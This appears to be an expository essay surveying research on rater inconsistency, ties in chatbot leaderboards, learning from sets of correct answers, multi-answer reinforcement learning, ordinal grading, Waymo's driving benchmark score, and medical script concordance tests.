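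Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of data used to train chatbots, for cases in which the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The same person can find such an answer balanced at one time and evasive at another.

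These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. The categories also depend partly on the subject matter. A large swing on a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting supposedly gives no basis for a preference, while a similar swing on a controversial question counts as constructed. But someone whose scores for a greeting swing may be quite sure that "Hi there!" is an acceptable reply and not know whether "acceptable" means 50 or 100. That person has a stable opinion without a stable score, and might give the same answer every time if asked only whether the reply was acceptable.

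Wording can also change a person's rating. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical version of it. The rater may not have understood the technical version, in which case the 0 reflects a lack of knowledge more than a preference formed on the spot.

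Rater inconsistency did not average out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates every request 100, or every request 0, is perfectly consistent. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

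Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain the inconsistencies. In the study, they remained among people who passed attention checks, and demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation between raters. So developers can't solve the problem by recruiting better raters.

Consistency checks also miss one important cause of disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply that reading faithfully for years. Their ratings then look like a clash of values, although clearer instructions might end it. Response sets combined with repeated ratings can separate some causes of an even split, but not all of them:

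| Cause of the split | Response sets | The same raters, asked again | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | Mostly one option each | Same answers | Keep both views |
| Both ratings are reasonable | Mostly both options | Same sets, though forced choices may change | Accept either rating |
| No opinion | No clear pattern | Different answers | Discount the ratings |
| Different readings of the question | Mostly one option each | Same answers | Clarify the instructions |

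Differences in values and differences in how raters read the question produce the same pattern of ratings, so a developer has to ask raters what they took the question to mean. Once it is clear that their values differ, the developer still has to decide how to combine the views of different groups, whatever rating form they use.

The checks cost money because each repeated item uses a rating that could have gone to a new one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset. This seems worthwhile for value-laden questions, but they accept that people's preferences are probably already stable when answers clearly differ in quality.

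### Ties on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people ask a question and compare two anonymous models' answers. *Chatbot Arena*, a guide to the site, lists four voting buttons: one for each model, "Tie" and "Both are bad". Arena's *FAQ* says the site uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into rankings. *Polyrating* (2024), a study of rating systems, describes how such a model can count a tie as half a win for each side.

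Counting a tie as half a win for each model brings their ratings closer together. Suppose model A wins 75% of the votes that have a winner against model B, and a third of all votes are ties. Without the ties, A's rating lead is ln 3, or about 1.10. With each tie counted as half a win, A's share of wins falls to two thirds and its lead to ln 2, or about 0.69. This is right if ties are evidence that the models are equally good, but not if they only show that the question was easy, as when both models are asked for the capital of France and reply "Paris".

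Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties improve ratings. They used three collections of votes from the site, totaling about 160,000 votes, and roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each collection were ties. Four rating systems took the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. Skipping the updates after ties improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and collection, even though the systems still had to predict the ties. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

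The gains were small, averaging 0.5% to 3% for each system. With Elo, a rating system from chess, accuracy on one collection rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. A leaderboard that fits all its votes at once, instead of updating after each one, might also respond differently. Still, if ties were good evidence of equal ability, ignoring a third of the votes should have made the predictions worse.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. These may be partly the same effect, since easy questions often have one factual answer. The gap between two models' ratings hardly affected the chance of a tie. Even among the 10% of votes with the widest gaps, ties were only 4% to 11% less likely.

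Easy questions can't explain most ties, though. Ties increased by 37% on the questions with the lowest difficulty ratings, but difficulty had no clear effect beyond that, and many ties were on other questions. Some voters probably saw two good answers to a hard question, and others may not have cared enough to choose. In all these cases the vote can be an accurate judgement of the two answers, but it is a mistake to treat it as a judgement of the two models, which might differ greatly on a harder question.

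The half-win rule also can't distinguish "Tie" from "Both are bad", because a rating system with only wins, losses and draws has to merge the two votes or discard one. *Polyrating* applies the same logic to benchmarks, counting a question as a draw if two models both answer it correctly or both answer it incorrectly. Two models that solve every problem in a test would therefore have the same record against each other as two that solve none.

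"Both are bad" is the only one of the four buttons that marks an answer as unacceptable. Arena could publish how often each model's answers get this verdict, ideally by type of question, since people may ask some models harder questions.

Arena's leaderboard now gives each model a unique rank and a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst position that the statistical uncertainty allows. Two models' spreads can overlap because the models have few votes, even if no voter ever called their answers equal. With enough votes the spreads may separate, and one model will rank clearly above the other even if most people would be content with either model's answers.

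## Can a model be trained on a set of correct answers?

A response set records every rating a person would accept, and a developer can treat a model's answers the same way. A set-valued target counts every acceptable answer as correct, so if someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "green" scores as well as "red". The goal can be for the model to produce one acceptable answer, which is all the rainbow question needs, or to produce several. A doctor with a puzzling patient may need several possible diagnoses, so a model that can produce only one would not be much use.

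Even the first goal is difficult, because developers seldom have the whole set of correct answers to train on. A demonstration usually shows only one of them.

### Learning from one correct answer per question

Maximum likelihood, the usual way of training on demonstrations, in effect copies the demonstrator's habits. Joshi and colleagues show that this works well when those habits are simple. If the demonstrator is always correct and follows one policy from a known set Π, the trained model's error rate after m demonstrations is at most 6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m, except with a small probability δ.

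But a person's habits can be far more complicated than the task. If a task has infinitely many questions and every answer is correct, a learner is perfectly accurate without training, yet no number of demonstrations would reveal which answers a particular person would pick on new questions. Joshi and colleagues therefore let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way, and assume only that the rule for marking answers is one of |R| known candidates.

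Maximum likelihood can then fail. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One candidate rule accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first rule is the true one, every demonstration is a 0, which fits both rules. A learner that matches the demonstrations and then follows any rule that fits them may pick the second rule and answer 1 to every new question. Those answers would all be wrong, however many demonstrations it had seen. Answering 0 would have been safe because both rules accept it.

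The example shows that maximizing likelihood does not by itself guarantee correct answers to new questions in this setting. It is limited evidence against ordinary training, because the proof covers a learner that can give any answer to new questions as long as it fits the old ones. A real network trained on thousands of zeros would almost certainly answer 0 again.

Joshi and colleagues' second example removes the learner's freedom by assuming that demonstrators use all correct answers equally often. In a version with colours, rule A accepts the seven rainbow colours, and rule B accepts red, brown, pink, black, white and grey. Rule A is true, but the demonstrator always answers "red". Under the equal-use assumption, "red" has a probability of 1/7 under rule A and 1/6 under rule B, so likelihood favours rule B. The trained model then spreads its answers evenly over rule B's six colours and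 is wrong five times in six. More demonstrations of "red" increase rule B's likelihood advantage.

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose doesn't try to predict the demonstrator. When demonstrations are always correct, it works like this:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer, and give the answer with the highest total.
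3. Look at the demonstrated answer and delete every rule that rejects it.
4. Among the remaining rules, double the weight of each one that rejects the learner's own answer.

The last step is surprising because the learner never finds out whether its own answer was right. Suppose there are eight rules, each with weight 1. Five accept "red", and no other answer has more support, so the learner answers "red". The demonstration is "green". Four rules accept "green", and two of those also accept "red". The learner deletes the four rules that reject "green", leaves the two that accept both colours at 1, and doubles the weight of the two that accept "green" but not "red". The total weight falls from 8 to 6.

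The total weight never rises. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the doubled rules, which accept the demonstration but not the learner's answer, can't outweigh the deleted rules that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstration. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the true rule's weight doubles. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A simple majority vote among the rules that fit the demonstrations is much worse, making almost half a million mistakes for some families of a million rules.

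To turn this procedure into a trained model, Joshi and colleagues run it once through m demonstrations and keep the policy from every step. The model answers each new question with one of these policies, picked at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate is at most (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m, where |R| is the number of rules. For a million rules, about 5,300 demonstrations guarantee an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and for a billion rules, about 7,500 are enough. The number of correct answers per question doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee requires no more demonstrations for mathematics problems with millions of valid solution texts than for problems with two.

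However, the formula depends on the number of rules, and a neural network can represent an enormous number of them. For a network with a billion parameters of 32 bits each, the bound gives no guarantee until there are about 355 billion demonstrations. A direct implementation would also have to store a weight for every rule. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models to future work, so the result concerns how much can be learned from demonstrations in principle.

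### What a single demonstration leaves out

The size of the set of acceptable answers matters again when there are infinitely many candidate rules. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of training information: the full set of correct answers, one correct answer, and feedback on whether the learner's proposed answer is correct.

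In one of their examples, every question has three possible answers, A, B and C. Under most of the candidate rules, A is always correct, along with either B or C depending on the question. Under one other rule, A is always wrong, and B and C are both always correct. The learner can find out which case holds by seeing all the correct answers to a single question, or by being told once whether A is correct. If A is correct, it can always answer A, and otherwise it can always answer B. But if the learner sees only a demonstrator's answers, and the demonstrator never happens to choose A, it can't tell which case holds. If it answers A, it may be wrong every time, and if it guesses between B and C, it may be wrong half the time.

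This is consistent with the bound from Joshi and colleagues. With n questions, the example has 2^n + 1 rules, and the logarithm of 2^n + 1 grows in proportion to n. The bound therefore requires more demonstrations than there are questions, and with that many the learner could memorise the answers.

Even when single demonstrations are enough to learn from, the learner may need many more examples than it would with full sets of correct answers. With full sets, halving the error takes roughly twice as many examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that with single demonstrations, halving the error can take roughly 2^ℓ times as many, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers to any question. If questions have up to three correct answers, that is eight times as many. This is the worst case, and for some equally complex families of rules, demonstrations are nearly as good as full sets. Their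 main results all assume a limit on ℓ, but a request such as "write a poem about autumn" has no obvious limit.

So far, one of the candidate rules has always been exactly right. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) also studies the case where none of them is. It measures regret, the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number of questions on which the best rule gives the wrong set of answers. Its example has three possible answers and three rules, each of which accepts two answers and rejects the third.

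| What the learner sees after each answer | Regret after T questions |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | At least T/9 |
| One correct answer, and whether its own was correct | Grows no faster than about √(T log T) |
| The full set of correct answers | At most log₂ 3, about 1.6 |

After 9,000 questions, the learner that sees only demonstrations may have made 1,000 more mistakes than the best rule, while the one that sees full sets has made fewer than two. This is because someone can show all three answers equally often even though one is wrong more often than the other two, so the demonstrations don't show which answer to avoid. One extra bit of information about the learner's own answer is enough to bring the average regret per question towards zero. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend it on checking some of the model's own answers than on collecting more demonstrations.

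Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give each answer a binary label. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable. It uses the same kind of score as DPO, based on log(π / π_ref), and pushes desirable answers above a reference point and undesirable ones below it. KTO never treats one thumbs-up answer as the winner and another as the loser. The reference point is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from its starting model, not a quality threshold.

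Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat comparison-based methods for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they split preference pairs and labeled the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. If a rater had been forced to pick red over green, green would be labeled undesirable even if both were acceptable. KTO can train a model to treat all acceptable answers as correct only if people judge each answer separately. For mathematics and code, verifiers now supply the same one-bit signal automatically, though a faulty verifier also rejects acceptable answers.

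Partial-label learning, an older field, also trains on sets of labels, but only one label in each set is true, and the learner has to work out which. For example, if a newspaper photograph of two people has a caption with both names, each face has two candidate names. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) describes the opposite case, a picture of several animals where naming any of them would be correct but the record contains only one. A developer who confuses the two kinds of set will either treat a wrong name as correct or search for a single correct answer that doesn't exist.

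### Showing several solutions to the same question

A developer can also collect more than one correct answer to each question. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tests what the extra answers add when the number of questions stays the same. The researchers trained copies of a model on its own correct solutions to 579 mathematics problems, using each problem about eight times. They gave one copy the same solution each time and another copy a new one. All the copies then went through further training that wasn't meant to teach mathematics. According to the paper's subtitle, repeated solutions make the model "fragile", so training on several solutions may help even when the user only wants one.

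The solutions also have to differ in substance. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give three solutions to a problem, each using a different approach, and compared it with a version trained only on the format. Accuracy improved mostly on problems that can be solved in more than one way, and among those it improved more on the harder ones. The paper sensibly adds that the model must be able to carry out each approach itself. If a model that can't do geometry is shown a geometric proof, it can imitate the text but doesn't gain a second way to reach the answer.

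Demonstrators also make mistakes, and then a learner benefits from being allowed to give several answers. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a question with two possible answers, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that must commit to one answer has to detect this small bias, and needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator's accuracy. If the learner may give two answers, it can give both without needing any demonstrations.

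The advantage of giving two answers holds more generally. To match a flawed demonstrator to within an error ε, a learner that gives one answer can need data in proportion to 1/ε², while giving two answers reduces this to 1/ε. But Chakraborty and Ma count a pair of answers as a success if either is right. This makes sense when software tests or an expert can pick the better one, but a user who can't tell which is better gains nothing from having both.

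### Training a model to list its answers

Doctors can often choose among several treatments, and researchers built systems that suggest several at once before language models were in wide use. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), Shengpu Tang and colleagues trained a policy that recommends a set of treatments. The set includes every treatment whose expected result is within a chosen margin of the best. The doctor then picks one, considering information the system lacks, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. The researchers tested the method on simulated problems and a real clinical task. Because the margin is relative to the best available treatment, the set always contains at least one treatment, even if none is acceptable.

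Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, brought the idea of a list to language models with a method called Multi-Answer RL. The model thinks once and then gives K different answers. For K = 3, the reward is

r(x, a₁) + r(x, a₂) + r(x, a₃),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If two of the answers are the same, the whole reward is zero. A policy that always answers "red" earns full marks from an ordinary verifier, but here it would have to add two more colours.

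A second version asks for a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracts

((q₁ − r(x, a₁))² + (q₂ − r(x, a₂))² + (q₃ − r(x, a₃))²) / 3.

Suppose the model lists tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first two are correct. The penalty is 0.31, so the reward is 1.69. With confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the reward would be 1.99. Squaring the errors encourages accurate confidences, because if an answer is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is lowest at a confidence of 0.4. Replacing a plausible answer with a clearly wrong one at a confidence of zero doesn't help the model either, because it avoids a penalty of at most a third of a point but gives up the chance of a full point.

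Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with K = 3 on three tasks, including medical diagnosis from a list of symptoms and short programming problems. For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer, then either sampled it three times or asked it for three answers. The table gives the results without confidence scores.

| Task and method | Listed answers that were correct | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
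|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: one-answer training, sampled three times | 62% | 50% | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis: one-answer training, asked for three | 67% | 42% | 695 |
| Diagnosis: Multi-Answer RL | 79% | 42% | 677 |
| Coding: one-answer training, sampled three times | 33% | 29% | 512 |
| Coding: one-answer training, asked for three | 32% | 35% | 695 |
| Coding: Multi-Answer RL | 45% | 49% | 235 |

On diagnosis, the share of correct answers rose from 62% to 79%, while the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%. The middle row suggests that the new training didn't cause this fall, since the model trained on single answers also dropped to 42% when the prompt asked for three. But the new training didn't reverse the fall either, and the reward doesn't encourage putting a correct answer first, because the sum is the same in any order. A developer whose users read only the first answer could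 give that answer extra weight in the reward.

The first column, which Puri and colleagues call "coverage", doesn't measure the share of the acceptable answers that the model found. The reference list for one patient in the paper has nine diagnoses, so three different correct answers would be only a third of them. A model that samples the same correct diagnosis three times also scores 100%, so the measure understates, in one way, the benefit of having a model generate a list of answers. When each method gave 30 answers per patient, Multi-Answer RL produced about eight different diagnoses on average, and the one-answer model produced about four.

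Two inconsistencies make the size of the gain uncertain. Puri and colleagues pick the one-answer model's "first" answer at random from its three samples, so its accuracy should equal the share of correct answers among the samples. But the first answer's accuracy is 50% and the share is 62%, so the first answer was probably marked by a stricter standard. The other inconsistency is that a separate evaluation on 5,000 patients found that 68% of the answers from Multi-Answer RL with K = 3 were correct, not 79%. If 68% is closer to the truth, the training adds little to just asking for three answers. In the same evaluation, the share was 78% for lists of two and 62% for lists of five, so longer lists contain more correct diagnoses but a larger share of wrong ones.

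The reference lists also raise the problem from partial-label learning, because they are differential diagnoses and the patient may have only one of the conditions. Counting every entry as correct is fair if the task is to write such a list, but 79% is not the chance that a listed diagnosis is the patient's actual illness.

On coding, 49% of first answers were correct, up from 29% after one-answer training, and the three programs together took less than half as many tokens. The baseline looks weak, though, because the model got 34% of first answers right before any of this training when asked for three programs. Some of the gain may therefore come from a one-answer run that went badly.

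The variety in the programs is also partly superficial. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differ. In one example from the paper, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three programs turn both numbers into text and compare the lengths, and differ only in that one stores the text in variables first. A model can therefore get the full reward for three programs by writing one and rearranging it twice. This is harder to do with diagnoses, because each answer has to match a name on the reference list exactly.

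Adding confidence scores reduced accuracy only slightly. On diagnosis, 77% of the listed answers were correct, and the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy for the first answer fell from 16 percentage points to 1. The scores were less reliable on trivia questions from which the researchers had removed key paragraphs. The right answer was among the three listed in fewer than 30% of cases, but the model's confidences tended to add up to 100%. It seems to have divided its confidence among the three answers without allowing for the chance that all of them were wrong.

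That matters because the method always produces exactly K answers. If a question has only one correct answer, a list of three must include at least two wrong ones, and the reader has only the confidence scores to tell which they are. Unlike prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, the list stays the same length however confident the model is.

### Scoring separate answers together

A model can also learn to give varied answers without writing lists. In set reinforcement learning, it answers the same prompt several times independently, and the developer scores the answers as a group. Hamid, Orney and colleagues point out in *Set Reinforcement Learning* that the group score can't be the average of the individual rewards. The average reward for n independent answers has the same expected value as the reward for a single answer, so the training would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

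One alternative is to score the group by its best answer. If each answer is correct with probability p, a correct answer raises the expected score of a group of n by (1 − p)^n. For groups of four, that is 0.66 when p is 10% and 0.0001 when p is 90%, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 in ordinary training. Scoring by the best answer therefore concentrates the training on questions the model usually gets wrong, and almost stops reinforcing an answer once it is reliable. But it doesn't reward variety among correct answers, because a model that always answers "red" already has a perfect score.

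Hamid and colleagues therefore also discuss a score that multiplies the average reward by a measure of diversity. The table shows both scores for pairs of answers to the rainbow question, with diversity set to 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

| Policy | Best of two | Average × diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Always red | 1 | 0 |
| Red or green, equally often | 1 | 0.50 |
| All seven colours, equally often | 1 | 0.86 |
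| Red or brown, equally often | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The second score favours the policy that uses all seven colours, as intended, but it also ranks the policy that answers "brown" half the time above the one that is always right. On a question with one correct answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", a model that always answers "Paris" would score zero, and the highest-scoring policy would be wrong half the time. A developer who uses this score needs to either restrict it to tasks with several acceptable answers or measure diversity in the reasoning, so that two routes to "Paris" count as different.

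All the answers in a group get the same score, which makes it hard to tell how much credit each one deserves. Hamid and colleagues draw more answers than a group needs and reuse them in many combinations. For example, eight answers form 70 different groups of four. To calculate an answer's credit, they take every group that contains it and add up how far each group's score was above or below average. Under the diversity score, a rare correct answer gets more credit than a common one because its groups are more varied.

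## What do graded bands keep that a yes-or-no line loses?

A set of correct answers gives full credit to everything in it. This works for naming a colour of the rainbow. But suppose a shop wants an email to a customer whose order is late. Replies A and B both apologise, explain the delay and give a new delivery date, in different words. Reply C gives the date but is clumsy, and reply D gets the customer's name wrong. The shop could send A, B or C, but would prefer A or B. A yes-or-no line can't record that preference. A ranking can, but it also has to put A above B or B above A.

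An ordinal band is one of a few ordered grades, such as unacceptable, acceptable and good. Answers in the same band count as equal. Here A and B are good, C is acceptable and D is unacceptable. An acceptable set has two bands, and a full ranking gives every answer its own band. Because band names have fixed meanings, a reader can see where the acceptable answers end, which a ranking doesn't show. The 1-to-4 scale that Aggarwal and Hu used for overspecified tests is a set of bands.

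Grades rank answers but don't measure how much better one is than another. A developer who codes the three grades as 1, 2 and 3 and averages them assumes that the gap between unacceptable and acceptable is the same size as the gap between acceptable and good. One good email and one unacceptable email then have the same average as two acceptable ones, though the shop might much prefer the two acceptable ones.

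### Training a model on ordered grades

Ordinal regression predicts grades without assuming equal steps. In its threshold form, the model gives each answer a score s, as a reward model does, and also learns cut-offs that divide the scores into bands. Three bands need two cut-offs, t₁ and a higher one, t₂. With the same function σ as in the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(unacceptable) = σ(t₁ − s)

P(acceptable) = σ(t₂ − s) − σ(t₁ − s)

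P(good) = 1 − σ(t₂ − s).

The penalty for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual grade. Training adjusts the scores and the cut-offs together to make the total penalty small. With cut-offs at 0 and 2, the predictions look like this:

| Score | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
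| 3 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

Grades, unlike comparisons, give the scores a fixed reference point, because all prompts share the same cut-offs. Adding 3 to the scores for one prompt would change the predicted grades. So if one request produced two fine emails and another produced two useless ones, the fitted scores would be higher for the fine emails.

Training also doesn't push apart the scores of two answers graded "acceptable". The penalty for each is lowest when its score is halfway between the cut-offs, so training pulls both scores towards that point. For two answers in the top band, the penalty for each keeps falling as its score rises, and the grades don't favour one over the other.

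Their scores may still differ by accident, and a policy trained on the raw scores would learn to favor the higher-scoring one. A developer can mostly avoid this by using the predicted probability of a good grade as the reward. With the cut-offs above, answers that score 6 and 8 have a 98.2% and 99.8% probability of being good, so they would earn nearly the same reward.

Raters may also differ in how strict they are. If strict and lenient raters grade some of the same answers, the model can learn separate cut-offs for each rater and a shared score for each answer. The developer then has to decide whose cut-off to use to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

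### How Waymo grades a planned path

The self-driving car company Waymo uses graded answers in a public benchmark, described by Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *WOD-E2E*. The benchmark has 4,021 recordings of driving, each 20 seconds long, chosen because they show rare situations such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter. A system receives camera images, the car's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, then plans the car's path for the next five seconds.

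The common way to score such a plan is to measure its average distance from one reference path, usually the one the car took. Suppose a box lies in the lane and the recorded car passed 1.5 metres to the left of it. A plan that passes 1.5 metres to the right may be just as safe, but beside the box it is 3 metres from the recorded path. A plan that leads straight into the box is only 1.5 metres away, so it gets the better score.

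Waymo's alternative, the Rater Feedback Score, compares the plan with three paths that people have graded. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths, and an automatic filter cuts them to a varied shortlist, usually of fewer than 12. Raters choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate, and grade each from 0 to 10. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. They say at least one of the three always scores above 6, but their chart of the ratings includes top scores of exactly 6.

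Around each of the three paths is a tolerance region, which the benchmark checks at 3 and 5 seconds. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster, a plan may be up to 1 metre off to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values for a car that is barely moving. To measure how far a plan is from a graded path, the benchmark divides the sideways error and the lengthwise error by their limits and takes the larger result, d. If the path has a rating of s, the plan earns

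s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0).

A plan inside the region has a d of at most 1 and earns the full rating. Outside the region, each additional unit of d divides the credit by 10. Xu and colleagues average the results at 3 and 5 seconds and raise any score below 4 to 4.

Suppose a plan is 1.3 units from a path rated 8. It earns 8 × 0.1^0.3 from that path, or about 4.0. If the plan also lies inside the region of a path rated 5, it earns 5 from that one, and its score is 5.

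Waymo's descriptions differ on which of the three paths counts. Xu and colleagues use the path that gives the plan the most credit. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the official competition page, matches the plan with the closest path and uses only that path's rating. In the example, both rules give 5 because the lower-rated path is also the closer one. But a plan 0.9 units from a path rated 10 and 0.4 units from a path rated 5 would get 10 under the first rule and 5 under the second.

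*MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) also uses the closest path but gives a different formula, in which credit starts to fall at an error of 0.5 and never drops below a tenth of the rating. For leaderboard results, the definition to follow is the one on the official page, but anyone who computes the score themselves should check it against Waymo's scoring code.

The two descriptions also differ on the minimum score of 4. The official page applies it only to plans outside every region. Read literally, this means a plan that follows a path rated 2 gets 2 points, while a plan far from every graded path gets 4. Xu and colleagues apply the minimum to every plan, so both would get 4.

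Under either version, a safe path that no rater graded gets the same 4 points as a wrong turn. Keskar and colleagues object that three paths can't cover the range of feasible decisions. This is a good objection because a car can often slow down, wait, or pass an obstacle on either side at several speeds. Grading three paths is fairer than grading one, but the test can still be overspecified.

### When points for different faults add up

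The ratings are rubric scores that combine separate criteria. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They may take off more when a path has several faults.

Under these rules, a path with a single near miss scores 8, and so does a path that brakes once and changes lanes once without need. Both scores are above 6, so an unsafe path and a merely inefficient one fall in the same band. Experienced raters may well mark dangerous paths more harshly than this, but the published rules list extra deductions only for combined faults.

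Any rubric that adds up points can have this problem, because good marks on some criteria can make up for a failure on another. In the late-order email, a polite tone and a clear layout could outweigh a wrong delivery date. A rubric can keep the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers by putting any answer with certain faults in the lowest band, whatever its other marks. The points then serve only to rank the answers that pass.

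### Does the graded score change the ranking?

Xu and colleagues compared the two measures on 19 submitted systems and found that they were only roughly related. A system called WayNet was among the best by distance but scored lower than most on the raters' measure, while HMVLM did the reverse.

A later table by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, lists 13 entries with both measures. The five with the highest graded scores also have the five smallest distance errors, in nearly the same order. The next seven come out almost exactly in reverse:

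| System | Rater Feedback Score (higher is better) | Distance error over 5 seconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| DrivoR | 7.71 | 3.07 |
| dVLM-AD | 7.63 | 3.02 |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.53 | 3.02 |
| DrivePI | 7.52 | 2.91 |

The supplement to the conference version of Waymo's paper, *WOD-E2E* (2026), tests whether the graded score ranks paths better than distance does. In a simulator where other road users react to the car, the researchers had the car follow paths that raters had graded and checked for collisions, leaving the road and similar failures. The path with the best graded score matched the simulator's best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path ranked best by distance. With three paths to choose from, guessing would give 33%.

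This is good evidence that the raters can recognise a good path. It provides little evidence about whether the tolerance regions, the decay and the minimum of 4 give sensible scores to new plans, because a path that raters have already graded mostly just receives its own rating.

The absolute scores need careful interpretation. Keskar and colleagues' system scored 7.343 on the test set and 7.341 when they replaced all the camera images with blank ones. The car's recent movements and the route instruction were enough to score well above 6, which is supposed to be the minimum for a safe path. An average can hide many bad plans, especially when no plan can score below 4, so a developer who wants to know how often a system drives acceptably should report the share of plans that reach 6 as well as the average.

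The best published score as of October 2026 is 8.135, only about 0.8 points above the score of a system that can't see the road. It comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), which presents a method for adjusting how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences the path it plans. The next best scores in the paper's list are 8.079, 8.046 and 8.043.

Some of these gaps are probably too small to mean anything. Li and colleagues scored 8.046 by combining two models that they had trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. On their own, those models scored 7.998 and 7.945, a difference of 0.054. First and second place on the list are 0.056 apart, and third and fourth are 0.003 apart. Two training runs give only a crude estimate of the noise, but they suggest that the leaderboard would be less misleading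 if it put systems this close in the same band.

### Grading when doctors disagree

Medical schools use graded answers in script concordance tests, which assess how well students reason when the evidence is unclear. Each question describes a patient, a possible diagnosis and a new finding. The student rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same questions.

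Under the usual scoring rule, an answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. A student then gets full credit for +1, half for +2, a sixth for 0 and nothing for a negative answer. A yes-or-no key that accepts only +1 would give +2 and −2 the same score of zero.

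The credit measures how popular an answer is, though, rather than how acceptable. If all ten experts found +2 reasonable but only three put it first, it would still earn only half credit. And if the one expert who chose 0 had misread the question, 0 would still earn credit. Asking experts for response sets would help with the first problem, and a larger panel would help with the second.

Language models have done worse on these tests than on ordinary medical exams. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that McCoy and colleagues had earlier given four leading models 750 such questions, and that the models consistently did worse than expert clinicians.

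Mehandru and colleagues built a related test from 194 real emergency cases, with 787 questions. Two emergency physicians answered each question, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave the same grade only 52.6% of the time, so a rule that required an exact match would often fail a competent doctor. The researchers instead used a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more. If the physicians settled on +2, answering +1 receives a quarter of the penalty for answering −2.

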